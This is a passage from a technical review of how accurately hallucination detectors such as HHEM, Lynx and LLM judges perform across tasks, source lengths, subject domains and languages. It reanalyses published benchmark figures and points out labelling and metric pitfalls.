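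Other detectors' high F1 scores on the descriptions can be misleading, because about 64% of the descriptions contain hallucinations and a detector that flagged every description would score well. *Leveraging Low-Level Symbolic Competences for Unsupervised Grounding in Hallucination Detection* (Vukovic, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lists an F1 of 78.3% for GPT-4-turbo as a judge. The model's recall was 100% and its precision 64.3%, the same as the base rate, so it must have flagged practically all of the descriptions. The score comes from the original tests by Niu and colleagues, who reported an average F1 of 63.4% for GPT-4-turbo over all of RAGTruth. On answers and summaries, its F1 was below 48%.

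Balanced accuracy removes this distortion. The figures below are calculated from the precision and recall that Vukovic and colleagues list, with Vectara's scores for HHEM added.

| Detector | Trained on RAGTruth? | Answers | Descriptions of data | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-1.0 | No | 53% | No score | 53% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | Yes | 74% | No score | 64% |
| LettuceDetect, large version | Yes | 83% | 85% | 73% |
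| RAG-HAT, 8 billion parameters | Yes | 84% | 89% | 77% |
| GPT-4-turbo as judge | No | 76% | 50% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | No | 74% | 71% | 74% |
| TeQHallu, using Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | 83% | 83% | 82% |

LettuceDetect has only 396 million parameters, and it does better on descriptions of data than on summaries. So a small classifier can handle JSON if it was trained on similar examples. HHEM-2.1-Open might do well for the same reason, if Vectara trained it on this part of RAGTruth. But LettuceDetect's result doesn't show how well HHEM would do, because HHEM is smaller and gives one score for the whole response, whereas LettuceDetect labels each word.

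Gemini 2.5 Flash (a 2025 model) and HHEM-2.1-Open both have a balanced accuracy of 74% on answers, but Gemini flags far more of them. It caught 156 of the 160 hallucinated answers and raised about 360 false alarms, while HHEM caught 87 and raised 43. A team that can review every flag might prefer Gemini, but a website that blocks flagged answers automatically would probably choose HHEM.

TeQHallu shows that a method can work across all three tasks without training on RAGTruth. It uses Gemini to turn the source into a database, write queries to look up each claim, and reconsider its first verdict. In one example, an LLM answered that the passages don't give the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The database contains a typical cost of $100 to $300 per square foot, so the answer is wrong. Answers often include statements like this about what the source doesn't contain, but summaries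 rarely do, so a detector trained on summaries has few examples of them to learn from. However, TeQHallu needs several LLM calls for every response, which small classifiers are meant to avoid.

*ORION Grounded in Context* (2025) describes a detector that was also not trained on RAGTruth. Its F1 over the whole test set was 0.83, just behind RAG-HAT's 0.84, which is good evidence that transfer is possible. It was weakest on descriptions of data, where it caught many hallucinations but raised too many false alarms. Its developers blame the difficulty of splitting formatted data into sensible chunks and the small amount of such data in their training set.

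Some researchers avoid the problem by leaving out reports from data. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) uses only RAGTruth's answers and summaries, because the data records are unlike natural text. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) recommends scoring each task separately, and *Verify with Caution* (2025) likewise splits RAGTruth into four parts, two of which are news.

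### Dialogue and the HAD comparison

The October 2025 paper by Xu and colleagues looks like a direct test of HHEM outside its usual task. It compares their HAD models with other detectors on "out-of-domain" data, including answers, dialogue and summaries from HaluEval. But "out-of-domain" refers to HAD's training data, and HHEM appears only in the two columns for summaries (HaluEval's and FaithBench's). These are the plain accuracies on HaluEval:

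| Detector | Answers | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open | Not tested | Not tested | 37.86% |
| Lynx, 8 billion parameters | 85.70% (copied from an earlier paper) | 60.25% | 68.45% |
| HAD, 14 billion parameters | 86.65% | 82.33% | 81.36% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 86.33% | 73.55% | 71.43% |

HHEM's accuracy of 37.86% is strange because random guessing would score about 50%. HHEM may have rejected many of the articles' original summaries and passed ChatGPT's altered versions. HaluEval counts the original summaries as faithful, but they can include details missing from the article. The set-up could also be wrong, since reading HHEM's scores the wrong way round would turn an accuracy of 62.14% into 37.86%. Xu and colleagues don't discuss the result, so it is weak evidence about HHEM either way.

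The input format may also have lowered Lynx's score on dialogue. Lynx expects a question, a source and an answer in three separate fields, but for everything except summaries, Xu and colleagues put the whole input in the question field and left the source field empty. Lynx's 60% on dialogue therefore reflects an unfamiliar input format as well as an unfamiliar task. Its 86% on answers comes from a different paper, so the gap between the two scores doesn't measure how badly Lynx transfers.

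HAD had an advantage on dialogue because its training data included dialogue with errors that GPT-4o had inserted. The detector by Rathmayr and colleagues was not trained on dialogue, and its AUC on HaluEval's dialogue was between 0.682 and 0.804, well below its results on answers. For HHEM, the closest to a dialogue test is probably TRUE, an older collection that Vectara used at launch and that includes some dialogue replies.

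### Sentences checked against their sources

LLM-AggreFact covers more tasks than RAGTruth does. Four of the ten datasets in its original version consist of summaries, and the other six have single statements checked against documents:

- **WiCE** has sentences from Wikipedia and the web pages they cite.
- **REVEAL** has the steps of LLMs' reasoning about a question.
- **ClaimVerify** has sentences from AI search engines and the pages they cite.
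- **FactCheck-GPT** has single facts taken from LLMs' responses.
- **ExpertQA** has answers to questions written by experts in 32 fields.
- **LFQA** has sentences from long answers that LLMs wrote using either relevant or random documents.

*MiniCheck* did not test HHEM, but it gives balanced accuracies for several similar detectors at a fixed cut-off:

| Dataset | SummaC, simpler version | AlignScore | MiniCheck, 770 million parameters | GPT-4 as judge |
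|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE | 62.8% | 66.0% | 72.2% | 80.4% |
| REVEAL | 85.3% | 85.3% | 86.2% | 87.8% |
| ClaimVerify | 69.7% | 69.6% | 74.6% | 67.6% |
| FactCheck-GPT | 75.2% | 74.3% | 74.7% | 79.9% |
| ExpertQA | 55.2% | 58.3% | 59.0% | 59.2% |
| LFQA | 77.6% | 84.5% | 85.2% | 83.1% |
| Average of these six | 71.0% | 73.0% | 75.3% | 76.3% |
| Average of the four summary sets | 63.3% | 66.4% | 73.8% | 73.6% |

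All four detectors do better on the other tasks than on summaries, even SummaC, which Laban and colleagues designed for summaries. So moving beyond summarisation doesn't in itself lower accuracy. The statements here are single sentences or shorter, which suits a detector that compares sentences, and some of the datasets are probably easy. In LFQA, for example, an LLM wrote some sentences from random documents, and these may have little to do with the question or the text that supports a good answer.

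Detector scores vary more within a task than between tasks. ExpertQA and LFQA both contain sentences from long answers, but AlignScore scores 26 points higher on LFQA. A developer told that a detector "works on question answering" therefore also needs to know which questions and documents it was tested on.

ExpertQA is hard for all the detectors tested. All 18 in the *MiniCheck* comparison scored between 52% and 60% on it, and newer models have not done much better. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) reports 46.1% for Astra, a frontier LLM, which is worse than guessing, and 60.5% for Jev, a specialised verifier that outputs a verdict without writing any text. This test had only about 45 claims per dataset, so the exact figures are unreliable. Still, because such different detectors all do poorly on ExpertQA, errors in its labels are a likely cause.

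Partial support is a problem in WiCE because its sentences, which people wrote for Wikipedia, often contain several facts, and LLM-AggreFact counts a partly supported claim as unsupported. On WiCE, GPT-4 is 8 points ahead of MiniCheck and 14 points ahead of AlignScore. On ClaimVerify, where the cited sentences come from search engines, all three small detectors beat GPT-4. GPT-4 is an old model, but the result shows that small classifiers can be useful for checking citations.

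In *MiniCheck*, splitting claims into individual facts to catch partial support made little difference to average scores, even though most sentences in the benchmark contain two to four facts. AlignScore gained 1.1 points, GPT-4 gained 0.3 and the MiniCheck model lost 1.4. The benchmark, LLM-AggreFact, also doesn't test the common case where a sentence cites two sources and takes half its content from each, because a single document is always enough to support each of its supported claims.

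### Two judges with the same average

*On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (Chaganti, July 2026) applied HHEM-2.1-Open to a much larger set of cited claims. The claims came from short research reports written by Qwen3-4B, an LLM small enough for a laptop. Each of the 63 tasks was based on the title and abstract of a recent paper on machine learning or language technology. In half of the runs, the LLM received the papers cited in the original paper ("gold" papers), and in the other half it received papers found by a search engine. It saw 400 to 1,500 characters of each paper.

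This produced 9,226 cited claims. The main scoring used an NLI model based on DeBERTa, which compared each claim with passages from the cited source and kept the highest score. HHEM then scored the same claims as a check. The NLI model rated 51.2% of the claims as supported, and HHEM rated 52.1% as supported. Chaganti concludes from these nearly identical rates that there is no systematic bias.

But the two judges disagreed about one claim in four. They gave the same verdict on 74.9% of the claims, which implies this breakdown for every 100 claims:

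| | HHEM: supported | HHEM: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| NLI model: supported | 39 | 12 |
| NLI model: unsupported | 13 | 36 |

The averages match only because the 12 and the 13 nearly cancel out. Two sets of labels assigned by coin flip would also each mark about half the claims as supported, and they would agree on about half. Kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, is only 0.50 here.

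If every claim is either supported or not, exactly one judge is right about each disputed claim. Their average accuracy is then at most about 87%, even if both are right whenever they agree. It could be much lower, because they may both be wrong about many of the claims they agree on, which is a real risk with detectors that may have learned from similar NLI data. If the judges are right whenever they agree, the true share of supported claims could be anywhere from 39% to 64%.

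The match also depends on the cut-off. With 1,500 characters of each gold paper, the NLI model found 58% of claims supported at a cut-off of 0.5, 69% at 0.3 and 51% at 0.7. Chaganti acknowledges that nobody labelled these claims by hand, so there is no way to tell which cut-off gives the correct rate, or which judge is right about a disputed claim.

Using two judges is still worthwhile, because it shows which findings depend on the choice of judge. These are the average support rates at the two extremes:

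| Papers supplied | Characters shown of each | NLI model | HHEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 400 | 36.7% | 41.9% |
| Gold | 1,500 | 58.0% | 64.5% |
| Found by search | 400 | 44.6% | 43.8% |
| Found by search | 1,500 | 58.1% | 60.7% |

Under both judges, the LLM makes more supported claims when it sees more of each paper, with an increase of at least 13 points in every comparison. The study's other main finding is that, with enough text, it makes no difference whether the LLM is given the right ("gold") papers. This finding is based on a gap of 0.1 points under the NLI model, but under HHEM the gap is 3.8 points in favour of gold papers. Two detectors can therefore agree on the overall average but support different conclusions.

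The same thing can happen on human-labelled data. In *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, Jev and Astra are 0.6 points apart overall on LLM-AggreFact, but they differ on all 11 datasets in its current version. Jev is 14 points ahead on ExpertQA and 20 points behind on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles.

### Agents' reports, code and tool output

Chaganti's reports are a small-scale version of what "deep research" agents produce. These agents are LLM systems that search the web and write long reports with citations. HHEM seems to have no published score against human labels on these agents' reports.

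Researchers who evaluate reports with cited claims mostly use LLMs instead of summarisation detectors. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) checks citations with prompted LLM judges, and human annotators showed substantial agreement with their verdicts. The check covers only sentences, not the numbers in tables. *DeepFact* (2026) uses a verification agent that searches for evidence. It found that even experts in the field were unreliable at labelling claims in these reports, so it lets the labels change when someone produces better evidence. A detector's accuracy on these reports will be hard to establish until the labels are more reliable.

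A detector also needs the right source to check each claim against. Writers don't repeat a citation after every sentence, so *DEER* (2025) traces uncited claims back to citations in earlier sentences or sections. Without this step, a large part of a report may go unchecked. In Chaganti's runs, between 51% and 64% of the sentences had no citation, so neither judge scored them.

HHEM performed poorly in a published test for coding agents. In *Beyond Document Grounding*, Kovács, He and colleagues (2026) took real fixes for software bugs, left about half of them correct, and used an LLM to insert small errors into the rest, such as a call to a function that doesn't exist. The source was the code before the fix, with definitions of the functions that the fix used. Of the 2,015 answers in the test set, 50.3% contained an error.

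| Detector | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 86% | 50% | 63% |
| Lynx, 8 billion parameters | 73% | 52% | 61% |
| Granite Guardian 4.1, 8 billion parameters | 90% | 53% | 66% |
| MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | 100% | 50% | 67% |

A program that flagged every answer would have an F1 of 67%, so none of these detectors is useful here. MiniCheck in effect flagged every answer. HHEM's figures imply that it flagged about 87% of the correct answers, so its balanced accuracy was about 50%. At the same cut-off of 0.5, HHEM flags only 3% of supported summaries and 6% of supported answers in RAGTruth. HHEM misses most errors in summaries, but a team that then used it on code without testing it would reject most correct work.

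A bug fix doesn't follow from its source in the way that a summary does, because it contains new code. Several different fixes might be equally good, and a fix only has to do what the user asked and use functions that exist. Kovács and colleagues found that the detectors usually treated newly written code as unsupported. So not every task reduces to checking whether one text follows from another, and a better entailment model would not solve the problem here.

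Training a detector on the task it will be used for helps. Kovács and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter detector on similar examples from other software projects, and it reached an F1 of 83.5% on whole answers. The errors in the test were inserted in the same way as those in its training data, so it had an advantage over the detectors in the table.

Detectors were also tested on tool output, meaning the text that a program returns to an agent, such as a list of failed tests. The typical mistake is a wrong file name, count or version number in an otherwise correct answer. HHEM has no score on this part. The newly trained detector had an F1 of 72% for finding the exact words at fault. gpt-oss-120b, an LLM judge with about 120 billion parameters, had 33%, but with the same prompt it reached 60% to 67% on research papers, software documentation and Wikipedia pages.

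## How do the length, subject and language of the source affect accuracy?

Nearly all the tests described so far use fairly short English sources. Many documents that businesses want to check against are much longer. According to *Fast and Faithful*, contracts often contain 15,000 to 30,000 tokens, very roughly 11,000 to 22,000 words. These business documents also cover specialised subjects, and many are in other languages.

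### Accepting long input and using it

HHEM-1.0 can read only about 400 words, but Vectara advertised its successor as having an "unlimited context window", meaning it accepts as much text as the hardware can handle. Users then don't have to shorten the source, but the model may still fail to connect a claim with a sentence thousands of words away, because it learns to make such connections only if its training requires them. Vectara later acknowledged this limitation in HHEM-2.1-Open, which accepts text of any length but is based on T5, a model trained mostly on short texts.

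*Fast and Faithful* describes an experiment in which a small reading model, with its input limit extended to 32,000 tokens, had to predict a hidden word that it could work out only from an earlier part of the text. After ordinary training on long documents, the model did well at short distances, but its accuracy dropped sharply when the earlier passage was more than 1,000 tokens away. Special training extended the reliable range to about 2,000 tokens. Beyond 4,000 tokens, the model did poorly with either kind of training.

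A short limit can still reduce accuracy more. The same developers tested two detectors on 337 responses about documents averaging 17,500 tokens. An LLM had inserted errors into half of the responses. Their own detector, with the 32,000-token limit, had a recall of 55%, compared with 6% for a detector with an 8,000-token limit.

The paper attributes the missed hallucinations to the shorter limit cutting off the evidence. But missing evidence should cause false alarms instead, because it makes supported claims look unsupported. The software may have cut off the response, which comes after the source in the input and is therefore removed first when text is cut from the end. Jing, Billa and Godbout (2024) warn in *On A Scale From 1 to 5* that HHEM-1.0 cuts from the end by default.

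Jing and colleagues at the travel company Expedia avoided the problem by dividing the source into overlapping segments, comparing the whole response with each segment and keeping the highest score. Like AlignScore, this method can't combine evidence from distant parts of the source. *Towards Long Context Hallucination Detection* (2025) instead has a small model process the pieces separately and then combine the information from them. On the paper's own dataset, this method beat LLM-based detectors and other small models.

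### Vectara's comparison of two HHEM versions

Vectara compared HHEM-2.1-Open with HHEM-2.3, its commercial model, on sources of different lengths. It used RAGTruth's answers and summaries, and both halves of TofuEval: interviews (MediaSum) and council meetings (MeetingBank). For each dataset, Vectara chose one or two lengths and tested the models separately on sources below and above them. It counted a score of 0.5 or less as a hallucination.

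On RAGTruth's summaries, the open model's recall was at most 0.377 in every length group, while the commercial model's was at least 0.758. The open model's median score for a hallucinated summary was at least 0.643 in every group, so it passed more than half of the hallucinated summaries. On answers, the open model's recall fell as the sources got longer, while the commercial model's rose.

TofuEval gave a less consistent picture. Vectara divided its transcripts at 4,608 characters, or nearly 800 words:

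| | HHEM-2.1-Open, shorter sources | HHEM-2.1-Open, longer sources | HHEM-2.3, shorter sources | HHEM-2.3, longer sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews, balanced accuracy | 71.57% | 62.58% | 78.48% | 78.2% |
| Meetings, balanced accuracy | 63.44% | 78.6% | 77.92% | 86% |

The open model's accuracy was 9 points lower on longer interviews but 15 points higher on longer meetings, so length alone can't explain the differences. Nearly all of the change was in recall, which fell from 0.526 to 0.328 on interviews and rose from 0.345 to 0.668 on meetings. Its specificity, calculated from these figures, stayed between 90% and 93% in all four groups. HHEM-2.3 also did better on the longer meetings, which suggests that the hallucinations there were easier to spot.

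Vectara's length comparison on RAGTruth must have included responses from the dataset's training set, although Vectara doesn't mention this. It chose the dividing lengths so that every group had at least 1,000 examples, but the test set has only 900 summaries and 900 answers. Vectara had used the training set to train HHEM-2.1-Open, which still missed most hallucinated summaries despite this advantage. If it trained HHEM-2.3 on the same responses, some of that model's high recall may come from being tested on its own training data.

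Vectara sells HHEM-2.3 and published the comparison to show why customers should pay for it. The interviews and meetings are better evidence than RAGTruth, though the training data is confidential. The test also doesn't assess very long documents separately, because its top length category starts below 800 words. A model could score well in that category overall and still fail on a 20,000-word contract.

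### TRIVIA+

*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRIVIA+, a dataset for testing detectors on longer sources. It has 3,224 answers to questions from five existing datasets, which include web searches, Wikipedia articles and medical papers. The sources average 9,300 characters, though half are under 2,800. The longest has 94,000, more than any source in the comparable datasets that Chen and colleagues found.

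Three LLMs wrote the answers: Gemma 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and a commercial model that the researchers couldn't name for legal reasons. To find more hallucinations, they kept only questions where the commercial model's answer shared few words with the reference answer. Between two and six people labelled each sentence, and an answer counted as hallucinated if any of its sentences was unsupported. By this rule, 35% of the answers were hallucinated. The labellers' agreement (kappa) was only 0.46.

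HHEM was not in the comparison. These are the F1 scores of some of the detectors that were:

| Detector | Under 1,000 characters | 1,000 to 5,000 | Over 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge | 0.712 | 0.722 | 0.621 |
| The same judge with three worked examples | 0.711 | 0.732 | 0.594 |
| SelfCheckGPT, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.739 | 0.732 | 0.508 |
| Mistral 7B, trained on TRIVIA+ | 0.725 | 0.702 | 0.504 |

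(SelfCheckGPT has an LLM answer the question several times and checks whether the answers agree.)

Chen and colleagues conclude that all the detectors get much worse on long sources, but this may not be true of Claude. F1 also falls when hallucinations are rarer, and 28% of the answers based on long sources contained hallucinations, compared with 40% for short sources. Claude's overall results imply a recall of 82% and a specificity of 71%. If both stayed the same at every length, its F1 would still fall from about 0.73 on short sources to 0.64 on long ones, as large a drop as the one in the table.

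The same calculation for the trained Mistral model predicts a drop of about 0.09, but its F1 fell by 0.22, so long sources do seem to have hurt it. A likely reason is that the researchers had to leave out the longest 16% of its training examples.

TRIVIA+ also comes with sets of deliberately wrong labels, which show how much a detector's score depends on who labelled the test. The judge that had three worked examples scored an F1 of 0.69 with human labels and 0.93 with labels written by another LLM judge, only 75% of which were right. The two judges made many of the same mistakes, and those shared mistakes counted as correct. Flipping 15% of the human labels at random lowered the first judge's score to 0.61.

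Wrong labels in the training data did less harm, lowering the Mistral model's F1 from 0.66 to between 0.63 and 0.64. The results show no clear difference between realistic and random labelling mistakes, although the paper's introduction describes realistic ones as much more damaging.

### Adding text around the same evidence

Short and long sources come with different questions, so a difference in accuracy between them may not be due to length. *PHANTOM* (Ji, Seyler and colleagues, 2025) kept the question, answer and evidence the same, taking passages of about 500 tokens from US company filings and surrounding them with more text from real filings, up to 30,000 tokens. Detectors got worse as the text grew longer, which is stronger evidence that length itself matters.

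Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Binary Detection*, used PHANTOM's filings to test an LLM judge on new hallucinations of nine types. They found no link between the length of the source and whether the judge missed a hallucination, but the improved version of their judge also received the correct answer, so it could find many errors without searching the filing. If the original version received it too, length would hardly matter. They also found that PHANTOM's hallucinated answers average 77 words and its faithful ones 35, so a detector could do fairly well on the original dataset just by flagging long answers.

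### Customer service and travel

Jing and colleagues tested HHEM-1.0 on text from Expedia's own services, including summaries of customer-support chats, short summaries of hotel reviews, and property descriptions written from JSON data. Because they had few real hallucinations, they used GPT-4o to insert contradictions and unsupported additions into correct sentences. One contradiction changed a booking's total from 1,078.84 to 899.50 Canadian dollars. One addition was that the total was roughly the price of a new iPhone 14.

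They converted HHEM's score to a scale from 1 (highly unfaithful) to 5 (highly faithful). A correct response should get 5 and an altered one 1, and the error is the distance from that target. The worst possible error is 4, and a detector that always answered 3 would have an error of 2. These are the average errors:

| Detector | Correct responses, whole | Correct single sentences | Contradictions | Unsupported additions |
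|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-1.0 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 1.02 | 2.24 |
| HHEM-1.0, retrained on contradictions | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.32 | 1.02 |
| HHEM-1.0, retrained on additions | 0.49 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 as judge | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.89 |

HHEM-1.0 did worse on additions than a detector that always answered 3. Its error of 2.24 corresponds to an average HHEM score of 0.56, which is above the usual threshold. In another test, Jing and colleagues added something to every sentence of 51 five-sentence summaries. HHEM-1.0 gave these summaries an average of 3.27 out of 5, or 0.57 on its own scale, while GPT-4 gave them 1.29.

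Retraining the detector on additions, with only a small amount of data, cut its error on them from 2.24 to 0.21 and nearly halved its error on contradictions. The first attempt used 400 correct and 400 altered examples and made the detector too strict. Going through the data three times instead of five fixed most of that strictness. All the training examples were property descriptions, but the detector also improved on the other kinds of text.

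However, retraining lowered the detector's scores for correct sentences, and its error on them rose from 0.57 to 0.90. If the hallucinations are half contradictions and half additions, the retrained detector has the lower average error only when more than about 21% of sentences are hallucinated. In Expedia's test, two-thirds of the single sentences were hallucinated. The higher error on correct sentences doesn't necessarily mean more false alarms, because they still scored 0.78 on average.

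GPT-4o wrote the additions for both training and testing, and many of them are odd. One summary reports that a customer was satisfied, "much like how Jane Goodall felt content" after her research on chimpanzees. A detector can learn to recognise such remarks without getting better at spotting a plausible but invented refund policy. These results suggest local retraining is promising, but the drop from 2.24 to 0.21 is probably larger than a company would get on real mistakes.

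### Law

In *HalluDetect*, Anaokar, Ganatra and colleagues (2025) tested HHEM-2.1 on 115 conversations between legal experts and a chatbot about Indian consumer law. Its recall was 98.4% and its precision 27.9%. By contrast, HHEM-2.1-Open misses about two-thirds of the hallucinations in RAGTruth's summaries but raises few false alarms.

The legal subject may have little to do with this. The chatbot also gave common-sense advice and asked questions, which weren't in the legal documents it had retrieved. HHEM might have been much more accurate on summaries of the same documents.

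The labels also put HHEM at a disadvantage. Annotators started from the output of the researchers' own detector, marked each flag as right or wrong, and added any hallucinations it had missed. That detector ignores unsupported statements it classifies as minor, which HHEM cannot do. The detector had 54% precision and 94% recall with GPT-4o mini, but its real lead over HHEM is probably smaller than these figures suggest.

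### Finance

*FinReflectKG* (Kumar, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested HHEM on 755 answers to questions about the annual reports of large US companies. HHEM's F1 was 0.848, but a program that passed every answer would have scored 0.81, because the target class was supported answers, which made up 68% of the set.

The paper's other figures together imply that, on financial reports, HHEM caught about 41% of the hallucinated answers and passed about 94% of the supported ones. On RAGTruth's everyday questions, HHEM-2.1-Open caught 54% and also passed 94%. Financial reports may be harder to check, or HHEM may do better on RAGTruth because it was trained on similar answers. The financial result is also slightly inflated, because the researchers picked the cut-off that worked best on the test data.

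HHEM still did better than the other specialised detectors in the study. The researchers measured the correlation between each detector's verdicts and the labels, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. HHEM scored 0.44, ahead of Lynx (0.37) and LettuceDetect (0.34) but behind two large LLM judges (0.49 and 0.51).

All the detectors did worse when the researchers added facts that software had extracted from the reports, sometimes incorrectly. HHEM's correlation dropped to 0.24, and the best judge's dropped from 0.51 to 0.21. This matters for companies that feed chatbots from automatically built databases, because a detector has to treat whatever it receives as the source.

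### Medicine and technical text

*Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* tested HHEM-2.1 on six sets of questions, two of them medical and two financial. HHEM was not among the leading detectors on any of them. On the medical questions, the best detectors were Prometheus, an LLM trained as a judge, and TLM, a product of Cleanlab, which ran the study.

The study counted an answer as bad if it was incorrect, whether or not the source supported it, so the ranking understates how well HHEM detects answers that the source doesn't support. The study also found that HHEM did better with the question added to the source text, which developers can easily try.

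Two medical datasets suggest that training an LLM to detect hallucinations helps more than training it on medicine. *MedHallu* (2025) has 10,000 questions and answers based on medical research, and general-purpose LLMs were better at finding its hallucinations than LLMs with extra medical training. *MedHal* (2025) trained a medical LLM to detect hallucinations, which raised its macro F1 by 0.26, to 0.67.

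Much the same seems to be true of technical text. In Kovács and colleagues' test on software bugs, a small detector trained on that task did far better than HHEM.

### Languages other than English

HHEM-2.1-Open supports only English, while Vectara lists 11 languages for HHEM-2.3. The company's posts about its multilingual models give accuracy figures only for English datasets. The list shows which languages Vectara intends the model to handle, but a buyer can't tell from it whether the model works as well in Hindi as in English.

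Results from other detectors suggest that HHEM's accuracy may differ between languages. *MultiHaluDet* (2026) tested detectors in four languages on translated versions of existing datasets, including HaluEval. With Mistral 7B as the underlying LLM, the best existing method scored 95.4 in English, 92.1 in French, 78.4 in Bangla and 62.3 in Amharic. The paper's own method, which unlike HHEM reads an LLM's internal states, also scored lower in Bangla (89.1) than in English (98.4). The paper links the decline to how much text in each language the underlying LLMs were trained on. HHEM's base models were also trained on large collections of text, so they may well have the same weakness.

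A less accurate detector can make an LLM seem to hallucinate more often than it does. In *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, Thoresen and Smart (2026) used software to generate hallucinations in 215 languages and trained detectors for 30 European ones. They also measured how often five LLMs hallucinated in English, Danish, German and Icelandic. The measured rates were higher in languages with less training text, especially Icelandic, where the smallest LLM hallucinated in up to 60% of its answers.

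A very small LLM probably makes more mistakes in Icelandic, but the Icelandic detector may also raise more false alarms, and the measured hallucination rate includes both. People would need to label a sample of answers in each language to tell them apart.

Some labelled data already exists. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (2025) created test sets in 30 languages and had people label the hallucinations in Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. All but Turkish are on Vectara's list for HHEM-2.3. *K-FinHallu* (2026) adds Korean, with conversations about finance, though it tested only LLM judges. Both datasets use artificial hallucinations, so they would be an imperfect test of HHEM-2.3, but they would show whether its accuracy drops sharply in any of the five languages other than Turkish.

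## Which kinds of response do these detectors misjudge?

A detector may pass one response and flag another with the same facts from the same source, just because the wording differs. Detectors learn mainly from plain statements that the source either supports or doesn't. Real answers also contain apologies, cautious guesses and introductions, which don't fit that pattern well.

### Refusals

If a refund policy doesn't mention sale items, a chatbot asked about them should say that the policy doesn't cover them. That answer is correct, but no sentence in the policy states it, so a detector that looks for a supporting passage may not find one.

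Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, gave two LLMs reference material that covered only some parts of a three-part question. One such question asked whether an overseas degree qualifies for a course, what English score the student needs and whether a 70% average is enough. Mohammadi labelled 20 responses by hand and scored them with RAGAS, which splits a response into statements and reports the share that the source supports.

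Five of the 20 responses contained no unsupported claims, but RAGAS gave all 20 less than full marks, and no cut-off score separated those five from the rest. RAGAS counted "I don't have that information" as unsupported, along with advice and sums based on figures in the material. The sample is small, and a stronger underlying LLM than Claude Haiku 4.5 might make fewer of these mistakes.

Researchers also disagree on how to label refusals. *OpenHalDet* (2026) gives "I don't know" its own label, beside "correct" and "hallucination", while *HalluScore* (2026) doesn't count it as a hallucination. *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025) puts refusals and hallucinations under one label because its aim is to find correct answers. A detector trained on such labels would learn to flag refusals, which is wrong for grounded output because a refusal contains nothing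 made up.

If a detector passes every refusal, a model that refused every question would score 100% for faithfulness, as *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) points out. Refusals therefore need to be counted separately. Vectara's leaderboard approximates this count by tracking very short responses.

### A medical assistant in Zanzibar

*MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) describes an app that answers clinical questions from nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. The app runs entirely on an Android device, searching 87 guideline documents and writing answers with a 4-billion-parameter LLM. To choose the LLM, Ren tested three models, each with three prompts, on the same 2,989 questions and relevant guideline passages.

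Ren used Lynx-70B, the larger version of the Lynx detector, to check every answer. Ren reports that its precision was only 0.36 to 0.57, depending on the model and prompt, so roughly half of its flags were false alarms. These included answers that left something out or declined to engage, which Ren does not count as hallucinations. Ren therefore used GPT-5 to reread every flagged answer and sort the flags into contradictions, unsupported additions, omissions, refusals and unclear cases.

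Lynx-70B is a large detector trained for this job, so the mistake isn't limited to small classifiers. General-purpose LLM judges can make it too. Ren also tried gpt-oss-120b, which had agreed fairly well with physicians when grading medical answers against a checklist. When used as a hallucination detector, it labelled refusals and omissions as hallucinations and failed the checks Ren had set in advance.

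These are GPT-5's counts for two of the three prompts, leaving out the unclear cases:

| Model and prompt | Contradictions and unsupported additions | Omissions | Refusals | Genuine share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, original prompt | 79 | 63 | 27 | 47% |
| Gemma 4, revised prompt | 99 | 26 | 7 | 75% |
| Gemma 3n, original prompt | 187 | 47 | 14 | 75% |
| Gemma 3n, revised prompt | 193 | 30 | 103 | 59% |
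| Qwen3.5-397B, original prompt | 75 | 9 | 1 | 88% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, revised prompt | 111 | 8 | 0 | 93% |

Most of the shares in the last column, calculated from the counts, are higher than the precision Ren reports. Ren describes the unclear cases as few, so they can't explain the gap. The reported range of 0.36 to 0.57 may come from a separate check of a smaller sample, so it probably understates the precision for the full set of answers.

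The false alarms would still have misled anyone who relied on Lynx alone. The revised prompt told the model to give first-line treatment instead of just sending the patient to a doctor. With this prompt, the genuine hallucinations among Lynx's flags on Gemma 4 rose from 79 to 99. Total flags fell from 169 to 132, but only because Gemma 4 refused and omitted less. For Gemma 3n, the same change added 78 flags, of which only six were genuine.

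GPT-5's sorting is itself unverified. No clinician has checked it, and the planned trial with nurses and midwives did not go ahead.

### Incomplete answers

An answer can leave out half of what the user needs and still be fully supported by its source. The labelling rules in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) reflect this by treating vague or incomplete answers as incorrect but not as hallucinations. The HAD detectors, by contrast, were trained to report omissions as one of 11 types of hallucination. A team that switches detectors may therefore see its chatbot's measured hallucination rate change even if the chatbot's answers stay the same.

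HHEM is unlikely to share Lynx's problem with omissions in the same form, because it isn't given a separate question that a response could answer incompletely. But its score may not measure support alone. In the Hugging Face discussion *Score Generation Discrepancy in vectara/hallucination_evaluation_model*, dhruv01 reported that HHEM gives about 0.93 when the source and the response are identical. An exact copy can't contain a hallucination, so the score should be 1.

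Vectara replied that such scores are hard to explain, but suggested that much of the training data consists of summaries, which are usually shorter than their sources, so the score may partly reflect summary quality. A drop from 1 to 0.93 doesn't change the verdict at a threshold of 0.5, but it could matter to a developer who uses 0.95.

### Hedges and dropped qualifiers

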